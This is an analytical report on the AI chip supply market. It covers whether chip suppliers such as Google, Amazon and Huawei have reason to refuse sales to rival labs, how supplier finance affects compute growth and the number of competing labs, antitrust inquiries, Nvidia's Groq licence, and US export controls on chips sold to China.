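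Google's stake in Anthropic makes it more expensive for Google to refuse to sell Anthropic chips. If Anthropic's value fell by 10%, Google would lose $14.7 billion on its shares. A chip shortage makes refusal less expensive, because another customer or Google's own lab would take the chips and Google would lose no chip profit.

| Case | Lost chip profit | Lost on shares | Model profit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
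| No stake, plenty of chips | $5 billion | none | More than $5 billion |
| No stake, shortage | none | none | Any gain at all |
| Google's stake, plenty of chips | $5 billion | $14.7 billion | More than $19.7 billion |
| Google's stake, shortage | none | $14.7 billion | More than $14.7 billion |

Google's $14.7 billion loss in this case would be only 13.4% of the roughly $110 billion that Anthropic's shareholders together would lose. In a shortage, the rule reduces to W > k × L, so refusal pays if the supplier's models capture a larger fraction of the rival's loss than the supplier owns of the rival. By this test, Google has a serious motive to refuse and Amazon does not. Gemini could plausibly capture more than 13.4% of Anthropic's loss, since it is one of a handful of leading model families. Amazon would need Nova to capture at least 14.6%, which is much less likely because most customers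 who left Claude would probably choose Gemini or an OpenAI model.

The rule leaves out contracts, which currently protect Anthropic. Anthropic has to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, but it can leave if Google seriously breaches the agreement and does not fix the breach. At a 50% margin, such a breach would put about $60 billion of Google's profit at risk, and Google could not count on a shortage lasting until 2033 to make up the loss. Meta, Oracle and OpenAI would also have good reason to reconsider their TPU orders, and competition authorities would have an obvious case to investigate.

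### What the suppliers have done so far

Google and Amazon have generally sold to their rivals. Google has supplied Anthropic for years, and has supplied more as Claude became a stronger competitor. It now plans to supply OpenAI, whose ChatGPT competes directly with Gemini. There is no well-documented case of either company refusing accelerators to a frontier lab that could pay for them.

A company that sells chips to rivals can still practise milder forms of foreclosure, such as delivering late, charging more or supplying an older generation of chips. Anthropic warns that its cloud suppliers may put their own needs first, or those of competing labs they have invested in. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such partnerships when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that worried regulators.

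Outsiders would struggle to detect these milder forms. Rijo notes that the published versions of Anthropic's contracts black out the price of each TPU pod (a group of connected chips) and the units of capacity that trigger Amazon's payments.

Anthropic's best defence against a supplier that refuses to sell to it is its ability to move work between chips. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the software that makes this possible, which took years to build. Anthropic has also arranged to rent up to $120.5 billion of Nvidia-based computing from SpaceX. From early 2027, either side can cancel with 90 days' notice, so this reserve is flexible but not dependable. Switching also works best when other suppliers have spare chips, so it protects a lab least during a shortage, when a supplier loses least by refusing to sell.

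Anthropic is also leasing data centers under a plan called Anthropic Direct, in which partners supply the land, power and buildings. This would make it less dependent on Google and Amazon for data centers. But Anthropic's lease with Broadcom is for TPU systems, so Google would still decide what the next chip could do and when it was ready.

### Huawei

Huawei makes Ascend accelerators and trains its own Pangu models, but it sells its chips in a very different market from Google and Amazon. US restrictions keep Nvidia's best chips out of China and prevent Huawei from using TSMC. The Chinese government also presses buyers to choose domestic chips. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told state-funded data centers to stop using foreign AI chips. As a result, some of Huawei's customers can't easily buy Nvidia's chips even if they would prefer them.

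Manufacturing limits how many of these customers Huawei can serve. Huawei relies mainly on SMIC, a Chinese foundry. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet machines, so it makes fine circuits by repeating steps on older equipment, which costs more and spoils more chips. Some earlier Ascend chips contained silicon that TSMC had made for another company, but TSMC stopped those shipments in 2024. High-bandwidth memory is also scarce because the United States restricts its export to China, and Huawei has begun developing its own.

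Huawei compensates for its slower chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910C chips into one system. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the system was about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell rack but used 3.9 times the electricity, or about 2.3 times as much for the same work. The extra electricity use is more acceptable in China than in the United States, since China can add power plants more easily than advanced chip factories.

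Huawei's customers include state-owned telecom operators, which build computing centers for public bodies and businesses, and the cloud divisions of Chinese technology companies. Baidu, which has its own models and chips, ordered 1,600 of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2023. The speech-technology company iFlytek trains its Spark models on Ascend chips, and China Telecom has used them to train large language models. The lab Zhipu used Ascend chips for GLM-Image, an image generator it released in January 2026.

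Huawei's own models are the clearest evidence that Ascend can support large training runs. In 2025 its researchers reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, which has 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. The training run achieved about 30% of the chips' theoretical speed, which is workable, but customers may not match it because Huawei's engineers know the hardware better.

The Chinese models with the most influence abroad in 2025 were trained on Nvidia hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a GPU Nvidia had weakened to meet US rules, and Moonshot used H800s for Kimi K2. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. After repeated failures, even with Huawei engineers on site, DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and used Ascend for inference. Newer Ascend chips may have solved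 some of these problems, but DeepSeek's experience fits the pattern elsewhere, where labs move inference to a new chip before training.

Foreclosure would make little sense for Huawei, even though it cannot meet demand for its chips. Its own model, Pangu, is not among China's most popular, so if DeepSeek were weakened, most of its customers would go to Alibaba or Moonshot. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, said in September 2025 that the company intended to make money from AI through hardware. The government also wants strong Chinese labs and could punish a company that held one back. But it could also press Huawei to supply one lab before another for political reasons, a risk the profit test doesn't capture.

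### How far these chips weaken Nvidia

Anthropic can already train and run Claude on TPUs and Trainium without depending mainly on Nvidia GPUs. OpenAI still depends on Nvidia much more. Parekh cites Jensen Huang's statement that OpenAI had committed about $600 billion to Nvidia servers through 2030, and the Ohio campus will use Nvidia systems almost exclusively. OpenAI will probably use TPUs more to supplement these orders than to replace them.

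Google's direct TPU sales are large but still far behind Nvidia's sales. Morgan Stanley expects Google's to reach $84 billion in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028, according to the Korean news report *"TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다* (정, 2026). Nvidia's own forecasts imply revenue of roughly $740 billion in its next fiscal year, about nine times the 2027 figure. The comparison excludes TPUs that Google rents out or keeps. Nvidia's gross margin is a better sign of competitive pressure. It remains high, and Nvidia attributes the decline it expects to memory prices, so customers have not yet used their alternatives to force a large price cut.

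The power that Nvidia loses goes mostly to Google and Amazon. Large labs gain some too, because they can make three suppliers compete for their business. But two of Anthropic's suppliers, Google and Amazon, also own 28% of its shares, take a fee on many of its sales and offer competing models. Start-ups gain less because they rarely have the engineers to tune their models for several kinds of chip or the money to reserve capacity before DeepMind takes it. Selling TPUs to Meta, Oracle and the AI clouds could spread this power more widely, provided that Google keeps selling its newest ones when its own lab also wants them.

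## Effects on the pace of frontier AI and on the number of labs

A new data center needs chips, a building with electricity, and money to pay for both. The scarcest of the three limits how much computing power a company can add, and having more of the other two makes no difference. In gigawatts:

capacity added = the smallest of: chips available, sites with power, money ÷ $60 billion

Jensen Huang estimates the full cost of a one-gigawatt site at $60 billion. If suppliers offered their customers $120 billion in share purchases, credit and guarantees, that would be enough for another two gigawatts.

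| Scarcest input | Chips for | Power for | Money for | Built without support | Built with support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10 GW | 12 GW | 12 GW | 10 GW | 10 GW |
| Money | 10 GW | 12 GW | 8 GW | 8 GW | 10 GW |
| Power | 10 GW | 8 GW | 12 GW | 8 GW | 8 GW, more in later years |

If chips are scarce, the support changes who gets them but not how many there are. If money is scarce, the support leads companies to build two more gigawatts. If power is scarce, the money can pay for new sites and grid connections, but those take years to finish.

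Some buyers can also be short of money while others are short of chips. Suppose factories can make chips for 10 gigawatts. Hyperscalers want 9 and can pay for all of it, while labs want 5 but can raise money for only 2. Funded orders total 11 gigawatts, and if the supplier fills the same fraction of each order, the labs get 1.8. A guarantee that lets the labs pay for all 5 raises funded orders to 14 and the labs' share to 3.6. The labs get about twice as many chips, so frontier training can speed up even though the total supply has not changed.

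### Which input was scarce in 2026

Conditions in 2026 resembled this last example, with chips scarce across the industry and credit scarce for labs and AI clouds in particular. In its filing for the July quarter, Nvidia reported "certain supply constraints" on its systems and warned that weak credit could hold back AI clouds and labs.

The chip shortage was probably the tighter limit on the total. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia expected demand to outgrow its supply. Nvidia has reason to exaggerate demand, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Labs therefore use some of any extra chips to serve customers rather than to train better models.

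If chip suppliers' money were already adding much to total computing power, growth should have sped up, because Nvidia's equity investments grew about fourteenfold in the year to July 2026. Epoch AI finds no such acceleration. The capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, compared with roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Epoch AI also sees some signs of a further slowdown, though these are not statistically significant.

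This test is fairly weak because growth might have slowed more without the suppliers' money, and Nvidia was between two generations of chips for part of the period. Much of the support is also for buildings that do not exist yet. Still, the figures suggest that supplier finance had not caused a surge in computing power by mid-2026.

Money is becoming scarcer even for the richest buyers. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They can still borrow, but they now have to persuade lenders as well as their own boards. If chip production catches up with demand while lenders become more cautious, a supplier's guarantee will add more to total computing capacity than it does during a chip shortage.

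Power may become the tightest limit in some places. Nvidia warns that permits, a lack of electricity or local opposition can delay a site, and that customers may postpone orders because they have nowhere to install the equipment. A guarantee helps a developer borrow, but it doesn't settle planning disputes any faster.

### How much supplier money could add

Nvidia's August forecasts were for demand up 100%, sales up 70%, and a quarter of its business from labs that need its help. These figures allow a rough upper estimate of how much computing depends on Nvidia's support. If this year's sales are 100, next year's orders are 200, and Nvidia can fill 170 of them. Suppose the supported labs also place a quarter of the 200 orders, or 50.

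| Supported orders that would disappear without Nvidia's help | Orders left | Sales | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 170 | None |
| Half | 175 | 170 | None |
| 60% | 170 | 170 | None |
| All | 150 | 150 | −12% |

Because other customers are waiting for the same chips, Nvidia's support for labs adds to its total sales only if more than 60% of the supported orders depend on that support. Even if all the supported orders depend on it, sales would be only 12% lower without it. The loss to the world's computing power would be smaller still, since some of the supported labs would buy TPUs or AMD chips instead.

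The estimate assumes that the waiting customers are real and have somewhere to put the chips. If 30 of the 200 orders are duplicates, there is no queue and every lost order reduces sales. The result also changes as supply grows. With the same demand and Nvidia's later forecast of about 75%, support would start to matter once half of the supported orders depended on it.

If new capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, a 12% loss of sales, from 170 to 150, is equivalent to a delay of about seven weeks. Nvidia's support for labs might therefore bring forward the world's computing power by up to seven weeks in that year, but probably by much less.

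The effect on a particular lab can be much larger. If a lab's computing power is growing at the world's pace, doubling its chips, as the guarantee nearly did in the earlier example, puts it about nine months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. A lab that is growing faster gains less time. Better algorithms and data also improve models, so nine months of extra computing power does not produce nine months of extra progress. But even half that lead would be valuable when labs release new models every few months.

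### When new factories begin to matter

Labs cannot keep growing faster than the world's supply of chips for long. If the leading labs used a quarter of all computing power and increased their use 3.5-fold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise to 35% after one year, 49% after two and 69% after three, reaching 100% soon after the fourth. After that, their growth would slow unless chip production sped up. With AI capital spending already approaching $1 trillion a year, Epoch AI thinks such an acceleration would require dramatic economic changes.

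Suppliers' own orders can affect that later period. Of the supply commitments Nvidia had made by July, $87 billion falls due in the fiscal year ending January 2028 and $88 billion in the year after. If Nvidia's sales grow by 75% and its margin is about 72% in the first of those years, the $87 billion would equal more than two-fifths of the cost of making its products that year.

The guarantees also help Nvidia place these orders. A memory maker needs two or three years to build a factory, and Nvidia risks less by promising to buy the output if it already knows where the chips will go. The Ohio guarantee did not increase chip production in 2026, but Nvidia signed it early enough to influence factories that will open in 2028.

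Support that adds little now could therefore add a good deal by the end of the decade. If production grows 2.5-fold a year, support that led suppliers to build 10% more capacity than they otherwise would have would bring forward a given level of production by about five weeks. An increase of 30% would bring it forward by about fifteen weeks.

Supplier credit could also slow the growth of computing power later. Memory makers cut investment sharply after a glut, and a lender that has lost money on one data center is slow to finance the next. If supplier credit led the industry to build more than users would pay for, computing power could grow faster until 2029 and then more slowly than it would have without the boom.

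### Who buys the chips

Nvidia's three largest direct customers provided 16%, 15% and 13% of its revenue in the first half of fiscal 2027, a total of 44%. A year earlier, only two customers exceeded 10%, at 20% and 15%. Some or all of the three may be server makers rather than cloud providers or AI labs. Companies based in Taiwan, where many large server makers have their headquarters, accounted for 28% of revenue in the July quarter.

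In its filing, Nvidia also mentions an unnamed "AI research and deployment company", the phrase OpenAI uses to describe itself, that contributes a meaningful amount of revenue by renting computing capacity from Nvidia's cloud customers. A lab can therefore be a meaningful source of revenue for Nvidia without buying chips from it directly.

The split between hyperscalers and other customers gives a better idea of where the chips go. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) lists $60.1 billion of sales to hyperscalers in the October quarter and $47.5 billion to AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises. The October 2025 figures below are calculated from the growth rates on the same page.

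| Quarter ending | Hyperscalers | Other data center customers | Hyperscalers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $24.2 billion | $16.9 billion | 59% |
| October 2025 | $35.1 billion | $16.1 billion | 69% |
| April 2026 | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | 57% |
| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 55% |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 56% |

Sales to the other customers almost tripled in the year to October 2026, while sales to hyperscalers rose by about 71%. This comparison overstates the shift away from hyperscalers, because their share was unusually high in October 2025. Their share fell by only four percentage points from July 2025 to July 2026, and it rose slightly in the latest quarter.

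The sales split between the categories depends on how Nvidia classifies a few large companies. In mid-2026 it moved one unnamed company into the hyperscale group because the company's business model had changed. Nvidia had originally reported hyperscale sales of $37.9 billion for the April quarter, almost exactly half of the data center total. The move raised that figure by $5.2 billion and the share to 57%. The company had made up about 14% of the other category, which is meant to represent many smaller customers.

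Revenue may also understate the hyperscalers' share of the chips. Epoch AI assumes in its estimates that they pay somewhat less per chip than other buyers.

### Who owns the computing power and who uses it

New chips quickly change who owns the world's computing power. If additions grow 2.5-fold a year and owners retire few old chips, about 60% of all computing power is less than a year old. A supplier that favours a minor owner for two years could make it a leading one, while a company that gets no new chips for two years falls far behind.

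The five largest hyperscalers have kept their lead so far, with 71% of all the computing power sold since 2022 at the end of 2025. Google alone holds around 25%, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*. About three-quarters of Google's computing power comes from its own TPUs, whereas the other hyperscalers rely mainly on Nvidia.

The concentration index is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000. Under US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. If the other four hyperscalers split their 46% evenly, the five together score about 1,150, and an uneven split would score somewhat more. Chip suppliers score about 4,800, based on shipment figures for late 2025. Accelerator supply is therefore extremely concentrated, but ownership only moderately so.

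Most frontier labs own little of the computing power they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs from hyperscalers, according to Epoch AI, although both have been adding other providers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that OpenAI mostly uses long-term contracts, so it can count on its chips for years without owning them. Google DeepMind is the main exception, since its parent company owns the chips and data centers.

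A site's owner can also compete with the lab that uses it. SpaceX's AI division built Colossus 1 to train its own Grok models. The site reached the equivalent of 200,000 H100s in February 2025 and was then the largest AI data center in the world. Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the site's user. Anthropic gained a huge cluster without waiting for a new building, but its access now depends on a competitor.

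### More labs, or the same labs with more chips

Suppliers have helped more companies compete. Nvidia has backed at least five companies that train models. Google, Amazon and AMD have backed Anthropic, which might otherwise have struggled to find enough chips to challenge OpenAI. Without suppliers' money, Google, Meta and Microsoft would be best able to pay for frontier training, because they can fund it from their older businesses.

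Nvidia also has customers in more countries than before. In the July quarter, it announced plans for gigawatt-scale sites in South Korea with SK Telecom, Naver and Brookfield, and for national AI infrastructure in Japan. TechPowerUp's reprint of Nvidia's November results also lists plans for up to two gigawatts in Australia by 2027. These are plans announced by the company selling the chips, and much of the capacity will probably run existing models for local businesses. But a country with a gigawatt of chips could at least consider training a large model.

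AI clouds spread the ownership of chips more than their use, because hyperscalers also rent from them. If Microsoft rents an AI cloud's whole building for OpenAI, the chip sale to that cloud counts as business outside the hyperscalers, even though the chips serve the largest lab. Nvidia says its newer capacity agreements are for start-ups, research organisations and governments. But the AI clouds may sell that capacity to whoever pays more, which in a shortage is likely to be a large lab.

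The size of the largest deals puts newcomers at a disadvantage. OpenAI's Ohio site alone covers 4.25 gigawatts, which would cost about $255 billion at Huang's estimate. Mistral's entire €3 billion funding round of September 2026 would pay for roughly a twentieth of one gigawatt. Mistral can rent instead of building, but a landlord with scarce capacity will want assurance that the tenant can pay for five years or more. Nvidia has used its own credit to provide that assurance for OpenAI, while start-ups that Nvidia has not chosen must provide it themselves.

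Suppliers also adapt their products to the labs they already work with. Nvidia is working with Anthropic to make its future chips suit Anthropic's models, according to the November results. Other labs will be able to buy those chips, but a lab whose models work in an unusual way may get less out of them.

The number of labs that can compete depends on how fast the cost of competing grows relative to the supply of computing power. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold a year. New computing power overall grows about 2.5-fold. If every serious competitor needed a site that kept up with the record, the number the world could equip would shrink by about a quarter each year:

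number of labs after t years = number today × (2.5 ÷ 3.3)^t

Ten such labs would fall to between seven and eight after one year and fewer than six after two. The formula is too pessimistic, because a lab can train across several smaller sites and doesn't have to match the leader's largest one. Labs can also divert chips from other uses, as they have been doing. But the formula shows why a larger supply of chips doesn't necessarily lead to more competitors.

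Weaker labs can still follow the leaders closely. According to Epoch AI's June analysis, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, although the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. Several of the labs that make those open-weight models are Chinese and have far fewer advanced chips than OpenAI or Anthropic. They can learn from published methods and from the closed models' answers, so catching up takes less computing power than leading. Large deals with suppliers therefore limit which labs can be first more than which labs can build a strong model.

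Money from chip suppliers has created a field of perhaps five or six well-equipped labs, where OpenAI and Google might otherwise have dominated. Anthropic has gained the most from it. The suppliers' deals have also made it more expensive to start a new lab, and much of the computing capacity due before 2030 is already under contract.

### What competition authorities have found

Nvidia discloses that competition authorities in the EU, the US, the UK, China and South Korea have sent it broad requests for information. They have asked how it allocates supply, which companies it invests in, what agreements it has with customers and partners, and what it is doing with foundation models. Such requests do not allege wrongdoing, and few of these inquiries have led to a public finding.

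| Authority | Subject | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Allocation, bundling, the Groq licence and several acquisitions | Investigation continuing |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic | Staff report in January 2025, without a finding of illegality |
| European Commission | Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, plus requests for information | Cleared the purchase in December 2024 |
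| UK Competition and Markets Authority | Cloud companies' partnerships with labs | Three large partnerships fell outside its merger rules |
| French Competition Authority | Nvidia's position in GPUs | Still asking which products form one market |
| China's market regulator | Promises Nvidia made when it bought Mellanox | Preliminary finding against Nvidia in September 2025 |
| South Korea's competition authority | Nvidia's sales, allocation and investments | Requests for information |

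The Federal Trade Commission's staff studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received shares or a portion of revenue, along with some rights to be consulted, and that the labs had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. The staff warned that the partnerships could make chips and skilled engineers harder for other companies to obtain, make it more expensive for a lab to change cloud provider, and give the cloud company confidential information about a competitor. They did not show that any of these effects had occurred.

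The study did not cover Nvidia, whose largest investments in labs came later, but its reasoning partly applies to Nvidia too. Nvidia's original plan to invest in OpenAI would have returned much of the investment as chip sales. However, Nvidia has no large cloud of its own, so it has less use for a lab's business secrets than Google does.

When the European Commission reviewed Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, it concluded that Nvidia probably holds a dominant position in data center GPUs. Dominance is legal in the EU, but a dominant company may not abuse its position by, for example, treating similar customers differently without good reason. The Commission cleared the purchase because customers had other software to choose from, and because it found that Nvidia had neither the ability nor the incentive to make its chips work badly with that software.

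The French case is older. Investigators searched Nvidia's French offices in September 2023. In a June 2024 opinion on generative AI, the authority expressed concern about the industry's dependence on CUDA and about Nvidia's investments in AI clouds such as CoreWeave. Reuters reported the next month that the authority was preparing formal charges. According to Nvidia's August 2026 filing, the authority was questioning whether gaming GPUs and data center GPUs are separate categories. It has to settle this before it can calculate a market share, but the answer may not change the outcome much because Nvidia leads in both. If new computing power doubles every nine months, the amount added each quarter grew more than tenfold between the search and that filing.

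China's case against Nvidia is the most advanced. When Nvidia bought the networking company Mellanox in 2020, the Chinese regulator made it promise to supply customers in China on fair terms. US export rules later required Nvidia to offer weaker chips there. The regulator's preliminary view is that Nvidia discriminated against Chinese customers and broke its promise by obeying those rules. Nvidia could face fines or limits on its networking business in China. The case has more to do with the conflict between the US and Chinese governments than with how Nvidia treats AI labs, but it shows that a promise made to win merger approval can still bind a supplier years later.

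### The Groq licence

Groq designed inference accelerators that kept a model's data in very fast memory on the chip. It announced its non-exclusive licence to Nvidia on 24 December 2025. Jonathan Ross and other senior staff moved to Nvidia. Groq kept its name, its cloud service and the right to license the same technology to others.

The structure matters because US law requires companies to report large purchases of shares or assets and then wait before completing them. An exclusive licence can count as an asset purchase, but a non-exclusive licence or hiring people normally doesn't. The Justice Department can still challenge such a deal afterwards if it harms competition, but by then the staff have moved and the companies have shared their plans.

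Nvidia accounts for its arrangement with Groq much like a purchase. Its balance sheet lists the money still due to Groq as "accrued purchase consideration", a term companies generally use when they buy a business. This suggests that Nvidia received more than permission to use some patents, though it does not prove that Nvidia bought Groq in the legal sense, because accounting rules and merger law apply different tests.

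The UK authority has examined a similar deal, in which Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection in 2024 and took a non-exclusive licence to its models. The authority decided that the deal counted as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection had been a weak competitor. By the same reasoning, an authority could review Nvidia's deal with Groq, although the outcome would depend on how strong a competitor Groq might have become.

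Groq's market share was tiny, and Cerebras, AMD, Google and Amazon all still offer alternatives for inference. By August 2026, Nvidia had a Groq-based accelerator in full production, which Groq could hardly have achieved so quickly alone, so customers got the technology sooner and in larger quantities. But they now buy it from the company that Groq was trying to undercut, and inference is the work that labs can most easily move off Nvidia's chips.

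### What remedies could change

An authority could require Nvidia to fill orders under published rules, with an independent monitor who has access to its order records and customer forecasts. Monitoring would reduce customers' fear of retaliation and might make them more willing to test other chips, but it would not increase the supply of accelerators.

A stronger rule could reserve some chips for smaller buyers. Ten percent of Nvidia's data center sales at the October pace is about $43 billion a year, which would buy roughly one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, enough to equip ten labs with 100 megawatts each. Most of these labs would still need someone to finance the buildings, and an authority would have to stop them from renting the chips to OpenAI or Anthropic at a profit.

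Bundling, which the Justice Department is reportedly examining, is easier to prohibit. Suppose a GPU that sells for $100 is worth $150 to a buyer during the shortage. Nvidia offers extra GPUs only to customers who also buy its networking equipment for $60, although a competitor sells equally good equipment for $40. The buyer accepts because it overpays by $20 on the network but gains $50 on the GPU. The competitor loses a sale it should have won. A ban would first help makers of networking equipment, and later labs that want to combine Nvidia's network with someone else's chips.

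Making suppliers sell their shares in labs would remove one reason for favouritism, but it could also reduce labs' funding. Investors would probably buy the suppliers' Anthropic shares if they were sold gradually, since orders for its flotation far exceeded the shares on offer. A weaker private lab might be unable to replace its supplier's money. An authority could instead let the supplier keep its shares but ban terms that tie them to purchases, or require it to keep information about a lab's orders from its own investment and model-training staff.

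An authority could also target exclusive sites, for example by striking out the exclusivity clause in the Ohio agreement. OpenAI could then install AMD chips, TPUs or its own Jalapeño there, but Nvidia might refuse to guarantee the next 3.8 gigawatts. The effect of that refusal would depend on which input was scarcest. In a chip shortage, other customers would take the GPUs and total computing power would barely change, but in a credit shortage the buildings might never go up.

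The Groq deal would be hard to reverse, because an authority cannot order engineers to return to a former employer. The authority could make Nvidia license its improvements to Groq's design to other chipmakers on reasonable terms. A competitor would still have to find customers, memory and factory capacity, and Nvidia has reserved much of the memory and factory capacity.

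## Suppliers' influence on export controls and chip law

The US government also affects which labs can compete, because it decides which countries may buy the best accelerators. Since October 2022, companies have needed a licence from the Commerce Department to ship powerful AI chips to China. The controls aim mainly to keep the chips from the Chinese military, but they affect every Chinese lab because the same chips could train models for the military or for a company like DeepSeek.

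The rules rate a chip mainly by its total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800 (989 × 16). A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China, and in October 2023 the Commerce Department added a lower tier that starts at 2,400 for many designs. Nvidia then offered China the H20, which scores about 2,370. The H20 calculates more slowly than the original H100 but has faster memory, which makes it useful for inference.

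### The H20 and the H200

In early April 2025 Jensen Huang attended a dinner at President Trump's Mar-a-Lago club, and NPR reported that the White House had dropped a plan to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip. Days later the government told Nvidia that the chip needed a licence. Few buyers outside China wanted the H20, so Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on its stock and supply orders, equal to about 10% of that quarter's revenue.

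Huang kept pressing, and in August the administration began to issue licences. Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed chips. Trump told reporters that he had asked for 20% and that Huang had talked him down.

The licences to sell H20 chips in China brought Nvidia little revenue. China's internet regulator summoned the company over possible backdoors in the chips, which Nvidia denied existed, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying them. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025. The US government's 15% share of those sales would have been $7.5 million.

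In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which scores nearly seven times as high as the H20. Under the terms set in January 2026, each H200 must pass an inspection in the United States before it goes to China. Because TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, they enter the country as imports, and Nvidia pays a 25% tariff on them. This avoids the legal objection to the 15% payment, which critics said was a tax on exports. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows taxes on imports.

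Nvidia has been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its customers. Suppose an H200 sells for $100 and costs $25 to make. A 25% tariff on the full price would cut Nvidia's gross profit from $75 to $50, so selling the chip elsewhere at the same price would earn Nvidia 50% more. During a shortage, Nvidia therefore has little reason to prefer a Chinese customer.

Nvidia discloses that the Chinese government restricted H200 purchases and that the company shipped only a fraction of what its licences allowed. It took a $0.4 billion charge for unwanted H200 stock and orders. Data center shipments to China were less than 1% of its data center revenue in the quarter to July 2026, or under $890 million. At perhaps $30,000 a chip, that is fewer than 30,000 H200s. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s, though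 it still made $2.4 billion in China in the latest quarter from less advanced chips.

Nvidia's Chinese business can look much larger in its breakdown of revenue by customer headquarters. Customers headquartered in China or Hong Kong provided $7.9 billion of revenue in the July quarter, about 8% of the total. That amount can include gaming chips and products that a Chinese server maker delivers to other countries.

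### Nvidia's case for selling to China

Nvidia argues that export controls help Huawei. In its view, Chinese programmers who cannot get Nvidia's chips will write software for Huawei's chips instead of CUDA, and Huawei can spend the profits on better chips and eventually sell them abroad.

The best evidence for this argument is the Chinese market. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's advanced AI chip sales had fallen from 95% to zero, and analysts expect Chinese designs to supply most of the AI chips the country buys. Export controls also haven't stopped Chinese labs from building open-weight models that are close behind the best closed ones.

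Opponents answer that chips are China's main shortage, so each one it imports adds to what its labs can do. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Huawei cannot yet fill the gap. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped about 22 times as much computing power as Huawei, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia after its training runs on Huawei's chips failed. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent Nvidia-powered computing abroad because they feared losing remote access to it. They would have had less reason to do this if Huawei's chips were good enough.

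China's refusal to buy weakens Nvidia's argument, because permission to sell cannot keep Chinese developers on American chips if their own government rejects the chips. Nvidia can plausibly reply that Beijing learned from the controls not to rely on American supplies, but this also implies that looser rules in 2026 came too late to win the market back.

China's refusal of Nvidia's H200 chips is hard for Nvidia's opponents to explain too, since a country desperate for chips would not normally reject them. The most likely explanation is that Chinese labs want to train their next models, while the government wants a domestic chip industry and can accept slower labs for a few years. Labs can also rent Nvidia's chips in other countries, so the refusal hurts them less than it seems to. Chips could therefore still be China's main shortage, but the H200 licences gave China much less than opponents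 feared.

### The GAIN AI Act

During a shortage, export rules also determine which customers wait. The GAIN AI Act of 2025 would have made chip suppliers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and other countries of concern. Suppose a supplier has 100 chips, American customers want 110 and Chinese customers want 20. The Chinese customers would get none, but they would get all 20 if the supplier could make 130. The act would have worked almost like an export ban during a shortage and cost suppliers little once the shortage ended.

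The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that two large cloud companies supported the act despite Nvidia's opposition, Microsoft publicly and Amazon privately. Anthropic also supported it. All three compete with Chinese customers for chips, and the act would have given them priority. Nvidia said the act would restrict competition worldwide. The act would also have limited Nvidia's freedom to choose who receives its chips first.

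The Senate included the act in its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, but the final bill left it out. Faisal reports that Nvidia, with the White House's backing, had lobbied to have the act removed.

### The bills of 2026

Jim Banks, the Republican senator behind the GAIN AI Act, now champions a stricter bill, the AI Overwatch Act. It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The table compares the act with the other bills.

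| Bill | What it would require | Suppliers' positions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | American buyers first | Nvidia opposed; Microsoft and Amazon in favour | Dropped from the 2025 defence bill |
| AI Overwatch Act | No Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months | Nvidia and AMD reportedly tried to soften it | Cleared for the 2026 defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported AI chips | Industry association opposed | Cleared for the 2026 defence bill |
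| Remote Access Security Act | Government power to stop Chinese firms renting restricted chips abroad | Would affect clouds most directly | Passed by the House; similar wording is in the AI Overwatch Act |
| MATCH Act | Tighter limits on chipmaking equipment for China | Would affect ASML and Tokyo Electron | Cleared for the 2026 defence bill |

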